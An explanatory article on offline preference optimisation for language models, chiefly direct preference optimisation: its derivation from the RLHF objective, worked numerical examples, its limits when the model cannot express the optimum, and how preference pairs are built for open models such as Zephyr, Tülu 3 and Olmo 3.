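# Offline preference optimisation: controlling the quality and behaviour of language model outputs

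## What offline preference optimisation is

Offline preference optimisation is a family of methods for training a language model on a fixed collection of comparisons between responses. Each comparison consists of a prompt and two responses, one of which a judge (a person or another model) marked as better. Training makes the model more likely to produce the kind of response the judge preferred, relative to the kind the judge rejected. The best-known method is direct preference optimisation (DPO). Developers use these methods to improve the general quality of a model's answers and to control particular behaviours, such as how long its answers are or how readily it refuses dangerous requests.

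### Probabilities of tokens and responses

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt and the response so far, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Software draws a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the response and repeats. Together, these probabilities define a distribution over all possible responses to the prompt. Researchers call the model a policy, a term from reinforcement learning.

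The probability of a complete response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the tokens before it. Take the prompt "Where is the Louvre?" and the three-token response "In Paris." If the model assigns a probability of 0.5 to "In", 0.8 to "Paris" and 0.9 to the full stop, the response has a probability of 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.36. Researchers usually work with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum: −0.69 − 0.22 − 0.11 = −1.02.

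Each additional token makes the sum more negative. A response of 500 tokens, each with a probability of 0.9, has a log-probability of about −53, however good it is. Log-probability is therefore a poor measure of a response's quality, and most preference methods instead use the change in log-probability between two models. If training moves the three probabilities above to 0.6, 0.9 and 0.9, the response's probability rises from 0.36 to 0.486. The basic unit of DPO is the log-ratio, the logarithm of the ratio of the new probability to the old, which is 0.30 here.

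### What imitation leaves out

Training usually begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) pointed out that predicting the next token of a web page is a different objective from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. In the second stage, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers narrow this gap by collecting prompts with good responses and training the model to raise the log-probability of those responses. Preference training comes next.

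SFT trains a model to imitate demonstrations, which has limits that more examples do not remove. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) noted in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* that the likelihood objective does not distinguish important errors, such as invented facts, from unimportant ones, such as a poor choice of synonym. It also trains the model to reproduce poor demonstrations along with good ones. A comparison carries information that a demonstration lacks, because it includes a worse response for the model to move away from. Comparisons are also often cheaper to collect, because people often find it easier to judge which of two responses is better than to write an expert one, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) observed in *Direct Preference Optimization*.

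Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023) measured the difference in *SLiC-HF*. They started with a model that had undergone SFT on summaries of Reddit posts and used 64,000 human comparisons of such summaries. Their measure was the win rate, here the share of posts for which a judge preferred the model's summary to a human-written reference. The starting model won 45% of the time. Further SFT on only the preferred summaries raised this to 52%. Training instead on both summaries in each pair, to make the model give the preferred one a higher probability, raised it to 83%.

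The judge was a model that the team had trained on the same human comparisons. The 83% model also wrote longer summaries (41 words on average, against 31 for the imitator), so the gap probably overstates the gain in quality. Human raters supported the direction of the result, but they judged a variant that contrasts summaries sampled from the model itself. On 100 posts, they picked that variant's summary as the best of four 73% of the time, and picked the summary of a model that had imitated the best of its own samples 5% of the time.

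### From comparisons to scores

The unit of data is the preference pair: a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected response. A pair records which response won and nothing about by how much. To train on such records, researchers need an assumption that links unseen quality to observed choices, and nearly all of them start from the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each response a score s and sets

P(A beats B) = σ(s_A − s_B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B)),

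where σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Equal scores give 50%. A gap of 1 gives 73%, a gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Only the gap matters, so adding 10 to both scores changes nothing.

Fitting the scores means making the recorded choices as probable as possible by minimising the average of −log σ(s_chosen − s_rejected) over the pairs. A pair contributes a loss of 0.31 if s_chosen is 1 higher than s_rejected, and 1.31 if it is 1 lower.

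The model allows for disagreement between judges. Researchers on the Stiennon team, for example, agreed with one another only 73% of the time when they compared summaries. But the model cannot represent a judge who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, because no set of scores can produce that pattern.

### The reference model and KL divergence

Scores that come from a finite set of comparisons are reliable only for responses similar to the ones people compared. Preference training therefore usually penalises the policy for moving away from a reference model, typically a frozen copy taken just after SFT. The usual measure of distance is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the average log-ratio of the policy's probability to the reference model's over responses the policy generates.

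Suppose only two responses to a prompt are possible and the reference model gives each a probability of 0.5. A policy that also gives each 0.5 has a KL divergence of zero. A policy that gives them 0.9 and 0.1 has a divergence of 0.9 × log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. Stiennon and colleagues used the penalty to discourage the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer and to keep its outputs close to those for which the scores are reliable.

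### RLHF, offline training and online training

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) combines these parts in three steps. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI began with SFT on about 13,000 prompts. Contractors then ranked the models' outputs on 33,000 prompts, and the team trained a reward model, a separate network that scores a response, to predict the rankings. In the last step, the policy wrote fresh responses to 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored them, and proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusted the policy to maximise the average score minus β (beta) times the KL divergence from the SFT model. A larger β keeps the policy closer to the SFT model. The results were strong, but PPO needs extra networks that may be as large as the policy, and generating text inside the training loop slows every update.

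Offline preference optimisation trains a model on a dataset that is completed beforehand and stays fixed, without generating new responses during training. In online training, the policy keeps producing new responses as it learns, and a judge assesses them. The two differ in their data but can use the same loss. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026), the technical report on a family of open Swiss models, describes using DPO both ways. The offline version trains on a fixed set of pairs. For each new batch of prompts, the online version generates several responses per prompt from the current policy, has a judge model score them, pairs the best with the worst and updates the weights.

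The terms "on-policy" and "off-policy" can be confused with "online" and "offline". Data are on-policy when the model being trained wrote the responses, and off-policy when another model or a person did. *Large Language Model Post-Training*, a survey by Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), separates who wrote the responses from whether the dataset is fixed. In the DPO procedure that Rafailov and colleagues outline, for example, the SFT model writes both responses in every pair. Training is offline because the dataset is fixed, but at the first update the responses are the policy's own. They become gradually less typical of the policy as it changes.

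### From 2017 to 2026

Researchers first used RLHF in 2017, on simulated robots and Atari games, and soon afterwards on text. By 2020, Stiennon and colleagues had a 1.3-billion-parameter summariser whose output people preferred to the human reference 61% of the time, against 43% for an SFT model ten times its size. In 2022, labellers preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter version of InstructGPT to the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters.

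Few groups outside the large laboratories could reproduce this. In May 2023, two papers proposed methods that avoided the reinforcement learning. SLiC-HF trained directly on the gap between two log-probabilities, with an extra term to keep the model near its SFT behaviour. DPO started from the RLHF objective and reduced it to a single loss on preference pairs, with no separate reward model. Nathan Lambert recalls in *Lecture 6* of a course on RLHF that it took people until about the autumn of 2023 to find data and settings that worked.

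*Zephyr* (Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues, 2023) showed how to train a chat model, with 7 billion parameters, without any human labels. GPT-4 rated four responses to each of 64,000 prompts, and DPO on the resulting pairs took two to four hours on 16 processors. Zephyr scored 7.34 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, while Meta's Llama 2 Chat, which was ten times larger and trained with RLHF, scored 6.86. GPT-4 also marked the test, so Zephyr's score partly reflects agreement with the model that rated its training data. Zephyr remained much weaker than the leading commercial models in mathematics and coding.

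A month later, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2023) applied nearly the same settings to a 70-billion-parameter model in *Camels in a Changing Climate*. Its win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of open-ended answers, rose from 86.6% to 95.1%, but its score on a multilingual question-answering test fell from 53.6 to 35.8. When a result of this kind shows better conversation, it is worth checking whether some other ability has declined.

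Open recipes then settled into a common order. The Allen Institute for AI released *Tulu 3* (2024) with checkpoints for three successive stages: SFT, DPO, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program checks the answer and no reward model is needed. *Olmo 3* (2025) follows the same order, and *WildTrace* (2026) describes these three methods as typical of a modern recipe. The offline stage can be very short. In *Limite 1B* (2026), a report on a small language model for mathematics, Prignano, Cirillo and colleagues used one pass over about 18,000 pairs. This stage came after a long phase of learning from a teacher model and before several runs of reinforcement learning.

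This order is a convention, and developers change it when another suits them better. Xu and colleagues placed DPO after reinforcement learning. They used fixed pairs only for their 70-billion-parameter model, where online DPO alone had produced short, brittle responses. Nvidia's practice varies from model to model. *Nemotron 3 Nano Omni* (2026) polishes behaviour in an offline stage that includes DPO, straight after SFT. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) uses RLHF for the same purpose, and *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) combines reinforcement learning with distillation from several teacher models on the student's own outputs.

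The leading closed laboratories disclose much less. OpenAI has sold DPO as a service, which *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) used to fine-tune GPT-4.1 mini, but this doesn't show whether OpenAI's own flagship models depend on the method. Lambert, who worked on both Zephyr and the 70-billion-parameter model that followed it, thinks that DPO produces a solid model but not the best one, and that laboratories with enough engineers reach higher peak performance by other means. This is an informed guess that outsiders can't check from what the closed laboratories publish.

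### The steps of the task

For a team that trains a model in this way, the work runs roughly as follows.

1. Choose a starting model and freeze a copy of it as the reference. The starting model should normally have had SFT already; when Tunstall and colleagues skipped that stage, DPO on the same pairs gave very poor results.
2. Build the preference pairs. The team decides which prompts to include, who or what writes the responses, and what the judge should count as better.
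3. Choose a loss, which turns each pair into a direction of change for the policy.
4. Set the strength of training: β, the learning rate and the number of passes over the data. Zephyr used a β of 0.1 and three passes.
5. Train. For each batch of pairs, the software computes the log-probability of both responses under the reference model and again under the policy, evaluates the loss and updates the policy's weights.
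6. Measure the result on prompts from outside the training set, with a win rate for general quality, a direct test of any particular behaviour the team wanted, and tests of abilities that should not have changed.
7. Look for damage that the loss does not register. The probability of the chosen responses may have fallen, or the model may have absorbed some accidental trait of the pairs.
8. Decide whether the fixed data have done enough, or whether the next round needs fresh responses from the newly trained model.

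## How direct preference optimisation works

The last step of RLHF is to find the policy that best trades reward against KL divergence, and in theory this problem has an exact solution. Rafailov and colleagues worked backwards from that solution to find the reward that would make a given policy the best one, and fitted that reward to the comparisons.

### The best policy for a known reward

Write x for a prompt, y for a response, r(x, y) for the reward, π(y|x) for the policy's probability and π_ref(y|x) for the reference model's. RLHF looks for the policy π that maximises

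average r(x, y) over responses from π − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The first term alone would put all the probability on the highest-scoring response. With the KL penalty, the best policy for each prompt is

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

Each response's reference probability is multiplied by a factor that grows with the response's reward. Z(x) is the sum of these products over all possible responses, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1.

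The proof takes two lines. Since the KL divergence is an average log-ratio, the objective is the average under π of r − β log(π/π_ref). Substituting the formula for π* turns this into

β log Z(x) − β × KL(π ‖ π*).

The first term does not depend on π. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the maximum is at π = π*.

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, with reference probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and rewards of 0, 1 and 2. At β = 1, multiplying each reference probability by exp(reward/β) gives 0.5 × 1 = 0.50, 0.3 × 2.72 = 0.82 and 0.2 × 7.39 = 1.48. These products sum to Z = 2.79, so C's new probability is 1.48/2.79 = 0.53. Halving β squares each exponential factor.

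| Policy | A | B | C | Average reward | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0 |
| Optimum at β = 1 | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.53 | 1.35 | 0.32 |
| Optimum at β = 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.80 | 1.76 | 0.92 |

A policy that always answered C would earn a reward of 2, but its KL divergence from the reference model would be 1.61. At β = 1 its net score would be 0.39, which is worse than the unchanged reference model's 0.70. A response gains probability only if its reward exceeds β log Z, which is 1.03 here. B's reward is above the reference model's average but below this threshold, so its probability falls from 0.30 to 0.29.

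### From the optimum to a loss

For a real language model nobody can compute Z. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^470 different responses of 100 tokens, and Z sums over all of them. DPO gets round this by taking logarithms and solving for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log[π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x).

In the example at β = 1, the three log-ratios are −1.03, −0.03 and 0.97. Adding log Z, which is 1.03, to each gives back the rewards 0, 1 and 2.

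The unknown Z depends on the prompt but not on the response, so it is the same for both responses in a preference pair. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the gap between two scores, and in the gap β log Z cancels. With y_w for the chosen response and y_l for the rejected one, this leaves

P(y_w beats y_l) = σ(β log[π*(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log[π*(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)]).

The last step is to put the trainable policy π in the place of the unknown π* and make the recorded choices as probable as possible:

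L_DPO = −average of log σ(β × margin),

where the margin is the chosen response's log-ratio minus the rejected response's. This is the ordinary loss for fitting Bradley-Terry scores, with β times the log-ratio as the score. That quantity is the implicit reward. The policy and the reference model together do the work of a reward model, which explains the paper's subtitle, "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model". The same substitution also works for rankings of more than two responses.

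Rafailov and colleagues proved that writing the reward this way does not limit which choices it can predict or which best policies it can lead to. Two rewards that differ only by an amount depending on the prompt predict the same choices and lead to the same best policy, and every family of such rewards contains exactly one of the form β times a log-ratio. The proof assumes that the reference model gives every response some probability. It also assumes that the policy can be any distribution, which matters a great deal.

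### One pair, worked through

Before training, the policy is identical to the reference model, so every log-ratio is zero and every pair has a loss of −log 0.5, or about 0.693. If the first logged loss is far from 0.693, there is usually a bug.

In one example pair, with β = 0.1, the reference model assigns a much higher probability to the rejected response than to the chosen one, perhaps because the rejected response is shorter. The trained model assigns both responses a log-probability of −118.

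| Response | Reference log-probability | After training | Log-ratio | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen | −120 | −118 | 2 | 0.2 |
| Rejected | −110 | −118 | −8 | −0.8 |

The margin is 2 − (−8) = 10, so β times the margin is 1. The predicted probability that the chosen response wins is σ(1) = 0.73, and the loss has fallen from 0.693 to 0.313. Most of the margin comes from the rejected response becoming less likely. The loss would be the same if both responses had ended at −122, even though the chosen response would then be less likely than at the start. It is common for the chosen response to become less likely, and a later section discusses this.

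### The gradient and its weight

The gradient of the loss for one pair shows what each update does:

−β × σ(β × [rejected log-ratio − chosen log-ratio]) × [∇log π(y_w|x) − ∇log π(y_l|x)].

Here ∇log π(y|x) is the direction in which to move the policy's weights to make response y more likely. Training moves the weights against the loss gradient, which pushes the policy to make the chosen response more likely and the rejected one less likely. The σ factor scales this update by the probability, under the policy's current implicit rewards, that the rejected response is preferred to the chosen one.

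For the worked pair, the factor starts at 0.5 and ends at 0.27. If training had moved the pair 10 units in the wrong direction, the factor would be 0.73, and at a margin of 50 it would be 0.007. Training therefore gives more weight to pairs that the implicit reward orders wrongly and almost none to pairs with a large margin.

β determines how quickly the gradient shrinks as the margin grows. The factor that scales the gradient is below 0.05 once β times the margin reaches 3, which takes a margin of 30 at β = 0.1 but only 6 at β = 0.5. The DPO loss contains no explicit KL penalty, and training does not measure the KL divergence.

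Rafailov and colleagues illustrated the importance of the weight with unlikelihood training, a simpler method that raises the log-probability of chosen responses and lowers that of rejected ones without the fading factor. A log-probability has no lower limit, so that objective can always improve by making a rejected response still less likely. On summarisation, the resulting model produced text such as the word "when" repeated dozens of times. (Anyone implementing the gradient by hand should use the formula in the main text of the DPO paper. The derivation in its appendix has the sign inside σ reversed, which would give the most weight to the pairs already in the right order.)

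### The 2023 experiments

The first experiments tested DPO on three tasks, with models of up to 6 billion parameters. These results are now old, but they established the method.

The most controlled task was to continue film reviews in a positive tone. The model was GPT-2-large, and a sentiment classifier served as the true reward, so the team could measure success exactly. They sampled four continuations for each of 25,000 review openings and used the classifier to label all six pairs in each set. They then did 22 training runs across DPO, PPO and the simpler methods, varying how far each could move from the reference model, and plotted reward against KL divergence throughout training. DPO earned the highest reward at every level of divergence, even compared with a version of PPO that used the true classifier as its reward. DPO and PPO have the same objective, so this gap suggests that PPO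 optimised it poorly.

Summarisation was a more realistic test. The team trained GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, on the human comparisons of Reddit summaries that Stiennon and colleagues had collected. GPT-4 then compared the models' summaries with human-written ones. DPO won about 61% of the time and PPO 57% at a sampling temperature of 0, where the model always picks the most likely token. At higher temperatures, PPO's win rate could fall to that of the untuned GPT-J, while DPO's fell much less. The team had barely tuned β, so DPO may have been able to do somewhat better.

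The same two models then summarised news articles, which neither had seen in preference training. DPO kept its lead, winning 36% of comparisons with the reference summaries at temperature 0 and 31% at temperature 0.25. PPO won 26% and 23%.

A human study checked whether GPT-4 was a fair judge. People preferred DPO's summaries (at temperature 0.25) to PPO's (at temperature 0) 58% of the time. The paper lists 272 respondents, which implies a sampling error of about 3 percentage points. GPT-4 also preferred DPO's summaries when asked to choose a concise summary (54%), but not when asked simply to choose the better one (47%), because it then favoured longer and more repetitive summaries than people did. With the concise prompt, GPT-4 agreed with people 67% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another (65%).

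The third task, single-turn dialogue, provides little evidence about PPO. The team had no SFT model for it, so they made a reference model by training Pythia-2.8B, another open model, to imitate the chosen responses. DPO then improved on the chosen responses, according to GPT-4, and roughly matched a far more compute-intensive method that draws 128 responses and keeps the one a reward model scores highest. But the only PPO model available performed no better than Pythia without fine-tuning, whatever prompt or temperature the team tried.

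These results show that DPO could match or beat the PPO implementations of early 2023 at modest scale. In later comparisons, better-tuned PPO has often outperformed DPO.

### Does DPO solve the same problem as RLHF?

Rafailov and colleagues presented DPO as a simpler way to optimise the RLHF objective. Their derivation supports this under four conditions:

- people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model;
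- the policy can represent any distribution over responses;
- there are enough comparisons to reveal how often each response wins;
- training finds the minimum of the loss.

When all four hold, both methods arrive at π*. It is easy to expect too much of π*, however. The formula for the optimum implies that

log-probability gap under π* = gap under the reference model + reward gap / β.

In the worked pair, the reference gap is −120 − (−110) = −10. If people prefer the chosen response 73% of the time, the reward gap is 1, and dividing it by a β of 0.1 gives 10. This cancels the reference gap, so the ideal policy assigns the two responses equal probability. If people prefer the chosen response only 62% of the time, the reward gap is 0.5, and under the ideal policy the rejected response is still about 150 times as likely as the chosen one.

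Under the four conditions, DPO and RLHF reach the same policy even when both rank the rejected response above the chosen one. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats such cases as a breakdown of the equivalence. Under its theorem, the two methods solve the same problem only if the RLHF optimum ranks the chosen response first in every pair. This requirement is too strong, because the derivation never uses that ranking. The paper acknowledges that RLHF can rank the rejected response higher.

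Its warning about reading the loss is sound, though, because DPO measures improvement over the reference model, and a lower loss does not mean that the policy now prefers the chosen response. Partway through training, the log-probabilities in the worked pair might be −119 for the chosen response and −113 for the rejected one. The margin is 4 and the loss has fallen to 0.513, but the rejected response is still about 400 times as likely. Yang and colleagues propose adding a required margin to the loss, so that training pushes the chosen response to become more likely than the rejected one.

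### When the policy cannot express the answer

Real models do not meet the second condition. A lookup table could represent any distribution if the entry for each response could be set independently, but a language model computes all its probabilities from one set of weights, so an update that changes one response's probability changes others too.

Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, worked out what the DPO loss does in this case. Each setting of the model's weights corresponds to one implicit reward function, and together these functions form a surface inside the much larger space of all possible reward functions. If the true reward lies on the surface, give or take an amount that depends only on the prompt, DPO finds it. Otherwise the estimation problem is misspecified, meaning that the family of models being fitted does not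 contain the truth. DPO then picks the point on the surface whose predicted choices are closest to the true ones, counting each pair as often as it appears in the data. The result therefore depends on which comparisons were collected most often.

Their example has three responses, here called D, E and F, with rewards of 1, 2 and 0. The policy has one adjustable number, θ, and its probabilities are proportional to e^θ for D, e^−θ for E and 1 for F. At θ = 0, each response has a probability of one third and the average reward is 1. Raising θ makes D more likely and E less likely. Since E is the best response, θ should go down.

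Suppose the dataset contains 50 comparisons of D with F, but only 5 each of D with E and E with F. People prefer D to F 73% of the time, and the policy can reflect this only by making D more likely than F, which requires a positive θ. At β = 1, the DPO loss is lowest at a θ of about 0.40. The probabilities become 0.47 for D, 0.32 for F and only 0.21 for E, the best response. The average reward falls from 1.00 before training to 0.90. With equal numbers of the three comparisons, the loss is lowest at a θ of about −0.43. E then gets a probability of 0.48, and the average reward rises to 1.17.

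Bad data cannot explain this failure. The calculation uses the exact rate at which people prefer each response, includes every possible pair and fully minimises the loss. The reference model also gives all three responses the same probability, so none of them is rare.

RLHF avoids this problem because it keeps the two stages separate. A reward model that can give each response any score learns the gaps between 1, 2 and 0, however often each pair appears. The policy stage then adjusts θ to raise the average reward, which cannot end below its starting value because θ = 0 is always an option and has zero KL divergence. This guarantee depends on the reward model being right.

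### A remedy, and how far it goes

Gopalan and colleagues propose AuxDPO, which gives DPO some of the flexibility of a separate reward model. During training, each response in the data has its own adjustable offset, which the loss adds to the response's implicit reward. Without restrictions, the offsets alone could fit all the preferences, and the policy would learn nothing. The method therefore allows only offsets that would leave the RLHF solution unchanged if added to the true reward.

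In the example, this restriction requires D and E to have the same offset. The true rewards of 1, 2 and 0 then split exactly into implicit rewards of −0.5, 0.5 and 0 (ignoring a shared constant) and offsets of 1.5, 1.5 and 0. Every comparison fits perfectly, so the counts no longer matter. At β = 1, θ is −0.5, the probability of E is 0.51 and the average reward is 1.20.

This is a large improvement on 0.90 but not quite the exact RLHF solution at β = 1, which has a θ of about −1.0 and an average reward of 1.42. The theory behind AuxDPO relies on an approximation that is accurate only for small movements away from the reference model, that is, when β is large.

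The team also tested the method on language models. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset, and measured its accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions from many subjects. Accuracy rose from 25.4% to 27.1% with DPO and to 39.3% with AuxDPO. On the history questions, DPO lowered accuracy from 38% to 33%, while AuxDPO raised it to 47%. AuxDPO also outperformed DPO on two smaller models, and the gap was clear when only the last block of the network, or a small adapter inside it, was trainable.

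It is less certain that the mechanism in the theory explains the gains when all of a model's weights are trained. There are then billions of adjustable weights and far fewer preference pairs, so enforcing the restriction exactly may rule out every offset except zero, which would turn AuxDPO back into DPO. In large models, the team enforced the restriction only loosely, one batch at a time, and took steps to stop the offsets from vanishing. The offsets might therefore help in some other way, such as by absorbing the effect of mislabelled pairs. The theory fits best when only a small adapter is trained.

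### When the reward model is limited too

A reward model is also a network with limits, so either method can perform better. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2026) analyses the possible cases, assuming unlimited data and perfect optimisation.

| | Reward model can express the true reward | Reward model cannot |
|---|---|---|
| **Policy can express the optimum** | Both methods reach it | DPO is at least as good |
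| **Policy cannot** | RLHF is at least as good | Either can win |

Their experiments with GPT-2-large followed this pattern. RLHF did better when they froze half of the policy's layers and gave it the true reward, and DPO did better when they trained the whole policy but only a small part of the reward model. These runs used online DPO, so they are stronger evidence for the general argument than for any claim about fixed datasets.

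Shi and colleagues expect the reward model to have an advantage when data is limited, because its target is simpler. A reward model only has to score a finished response. A policy chooses one token at a time, so its probabilities must also reflect how good the finished response is likely to be, given the tokens so far. In a constructed task where only a few of many features affect the reward, they proved that a reward model can learn from far fewer comparisons than DPO if its fitting procedure exploits this sparsity. When they trained both on between 1,000 and 9,000 real preference pairs, the reward model outperformed DPO as the data shrank.

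One proposed explanation for DPO's success on film reviews in 2023 is that PPO used a weak reward model, which started from GPT-2-large and was trained for only three passes over the data. This can explain only part of the gap, since PPO also did worse than DPO when it used the true classifier as its reward. The rest probably came from the difficulty of running PPO well, which proofs about ideal optima don't take into account.

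## Building the preference pairs

A model trained with DPO can learn only from the differences between the two responses in each pair. Developers therefore determine much of the outcome before training, when they choose the prompts, the sources of the responses, the judge, the rule for pairing responses and the filters.

*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) includes a preference pair for a maths prompt. Dani brings 30 cupcakes to a class of 27 pupils, a teacher and an aide, but three pupils are absent. How many cupcakes are left after everyone takes one? The chosen response counts 26 people and answers 4. The rejected response follows similar steps but omits the two adults and answers 6. Because the responses are similar in style, a model can mainly learn careful counting from this pair.

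### Prompts

The prompts determine which behaviours the pairs can compare. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) collected 63,967 prompts from six public sources for *UltraFeedback*, the dataset that Zephyr later used. About 20,000 came from conversations that ChatGPT users had shared, another 20,000 from two sets of instructions, and most of the rest from FLAN, a collection of older language tasks. They also included questions that invite false answers. They did not set out to include safety prompts, and they warn that models trained on the data may still behave badly when users try to provoke them.

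Adding prompts on a skill does not always improve that skill. For the Instruct version of Olmo 3, which answers without a long chain of reasoning, the Olmo team combined 50,000 prompts from a general mix with 50,000 from a single domain, and repeated this for each domain. Extra coding prompts lowered the coding scores. *Olmo 3* attributes such results to the paired responses, which may not differ usefully in coding quality even when more of the prompts are about coding. The team eventually composed nine mixes by hand and kept the one that worked best.

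Prompts that overlap with test questions would make later scores unreliable, so the Olmo team removed any training example that contained at least half of the eight-token sequences in a test question, ignoring stock phrases.

### Responses

For each UltraFeedback prompt, Cui and colleagues drew four models at random from a pool of 17, which ranged from small open models to GPT-4. The pool included several sizes of the same model family, such as Llama 2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, because these models write in similar ways but differ in ability. This makes the link between style and quality weaker. If only the best models used numbered lists, for example, training could reward the lists instead of the quality. The team also gave each model a randomly chosen principle to follow, such as a reminder to be honest, so that the answers would vary more.

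*Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison et al., 2024) used the same method with newer and stronger models, again collecting four responses per prompt. A later section discusses whether the model being trained should write the responses itself.

### Human judges, model judges and rules

Human judgement is slow and expensive to collect, so Cui and colleagues used GPT-4 as the judge for UltraFeedback. Their dataset yields 340,000 pairs, while the largest human-labelled dataset they list has about 118,000. To make the scores consistent, they had GPT-4 rate each response from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, with a written standard for every score. They also showed it all four responses to a prompt together and required it to give reasons.

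These steps may have helped a little. Cui and colleagues trained one reward model on the average of the four ratings and another on a single overall score. The first predicted human choices between answers to web-search questions 65% of the time and the second 62%, but the two performed almost equally on three other datasets. The gain could also come from GPT-4 seeing the responses side by side when it gave the four ratings, since it gave the overall scores to one response at a time.

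To check GPT-4 against people, the team asked three students to compare 400 pairs, with ties allowed. Any two students agreed on 55% to 58% of the pairs. GPT-4 agreed with an individual student 60% of the time and with the majority of the three 69% of the time. These figures look worse than the two-way agreement rates in earlier sections partly because, with ties as a third option, random choices would agree only 33% of the time. On this evidence, GPT-4 was about as good a judge as one student. It was less reliable on maths, coding and logic. When an expert worked out the correct answers, the students' votes matched them more closely than GPT-4's did.

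For Tülu 3, Lambert and colleagues used GPT-4o to score the responses on four aspects. The highest-scoring response became the chosen one, and a random lower-scoring response became the rejected one. This produced 271,409 pairs for the 8-billion-parameter model. Geng and colleagues estimated that the scoring cost about $10,000, or roughly one cent per response.

A simple rule can replace the judge. Geng and colleagues paired responses from the 3-billion-parameter and 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 models and always marked the larger model's response as better. This labelling adds no cost beyond generating the text. GPT-4o agreed with the rule on 80.5% of the pairs. A model trained on the rule's labels had an average benchmark score of 63.4, compared with 62.9 for one trained on GPT-4o's labels, so paying for a judge brought no measurable benefit for general ability on these pairs. But the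 rule can be systematically wrong, because a larger model is not better in every respect.

### The delta learning hypothesis

The Tülu 3 recipe uses models much stronger than the one being trained, both to write responses and to judge them. Geng and colleagues asked whether this is necessary. Their delta learning hypothesis is that a model can improve by learning from the difference (the delta) between two responses, even if neither is better than what it can already write.

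Write μ(x, y) for the quality of response y to prompt x. The hypothesis predicts that useful pairs exist in which:

- the quality of the chosen response is no higher than the model's current level, so SFT on it would not help and might do harm;
- preference training on the pair nevertheless raises the model above the quality of the chosen response.

The idea came from a pilot study. The team removed every UltraFeedback response written by a model that users had rated close to or above Llama 3.2 3B on a public ranking. Llama 3.1 8B, which was stronger than all the models whose responses remained, averaged 63.9 on eight benchmarks before training. SFT on the chosen responses lowered this average to 56.1, while DPO on the same pairs raised it to 64.5.

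A more controlled experiment defined quality as the number of bold headings in a response. The team took ordinary prompts, added a request for bold sections, had Llama 3.2 3B write answers with an exact number of them, and checked the counts with a program. They then trained the same model on 16,384 examples in various ways and counted the headings it produced for new prompts.

| Training | Average number of bold headings |
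|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| SFT on responses with 9 headings | 24.6 |
| SFT on responses with 3 headings | 4.4 |
| SFT on responses with 2 headings | 2.9 |
| DPO, preferring 3 headings to 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, preferring 2 headings to 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, with 3 headings in both | 6.1 |

Imitating responses with three headings lowered the model's heading count, because it produced more than three before training. Training the model to prefer three headings to two raised the count to 81.1, with nearly every word turned into a heading. The two DPO controls show that the direction of the preference caused the increase.

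This result is very strong evidence for the hypothesis, but it also shows a risk of using preference pairs to control behaviour. The pairs pushed the model in one direction without setting a point at which to stop, so a developer who wanted exactly three headings would have come much closer with SFT.

The pairs in the next test differed in general quality instead of a single trait. Llama 3.1 8B answered 50,000 prompts, and the team paired each answer, as the chosen response, with a rejected one from the weaker Llama 3.2 3B. The 8B model had written every chosen response, so none could be better than what it already produced. DPO on these pairs raised its average score from 63.9 to 64.3. SFT on its own answers lowered the average to 62.7, and DPO with the preferences reversed lowered it to 63.2. The gain of 0.4 is small, and the score on one reasoning test fell, so the contrast with the reversed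 preferences is more convincing than the gain.

### Matching Tülu 3 with small models

Geng and colleagues then tried to reproduce the gains from the Tülu 3 pairs using only responses written by models with at most 3 billion parameters. They kept the starting model (Tülu 3 8B after SFT) and the prompts, of which 264,806 remained after removing duplicates. One small model wrote every chosen response, and the next smaller model in its family wrote every rejected one. The scores below are averages over 11 benchmarks.

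| Preference data | Score of the model that wrote the chosen responses | Score after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 pairs | various stronger models | 63.0 |

The best small-model data matched the original data. It scored 0.4 higher, but this lead means little because the team picked the best of five random seeds, as the Tülu 3 developers had done. Generating the chosen responses took about 6% of the original computation. The recipe also matched the standard preference data for OLMo 2 7B, another open model, averaging 55.0 against 54.8.

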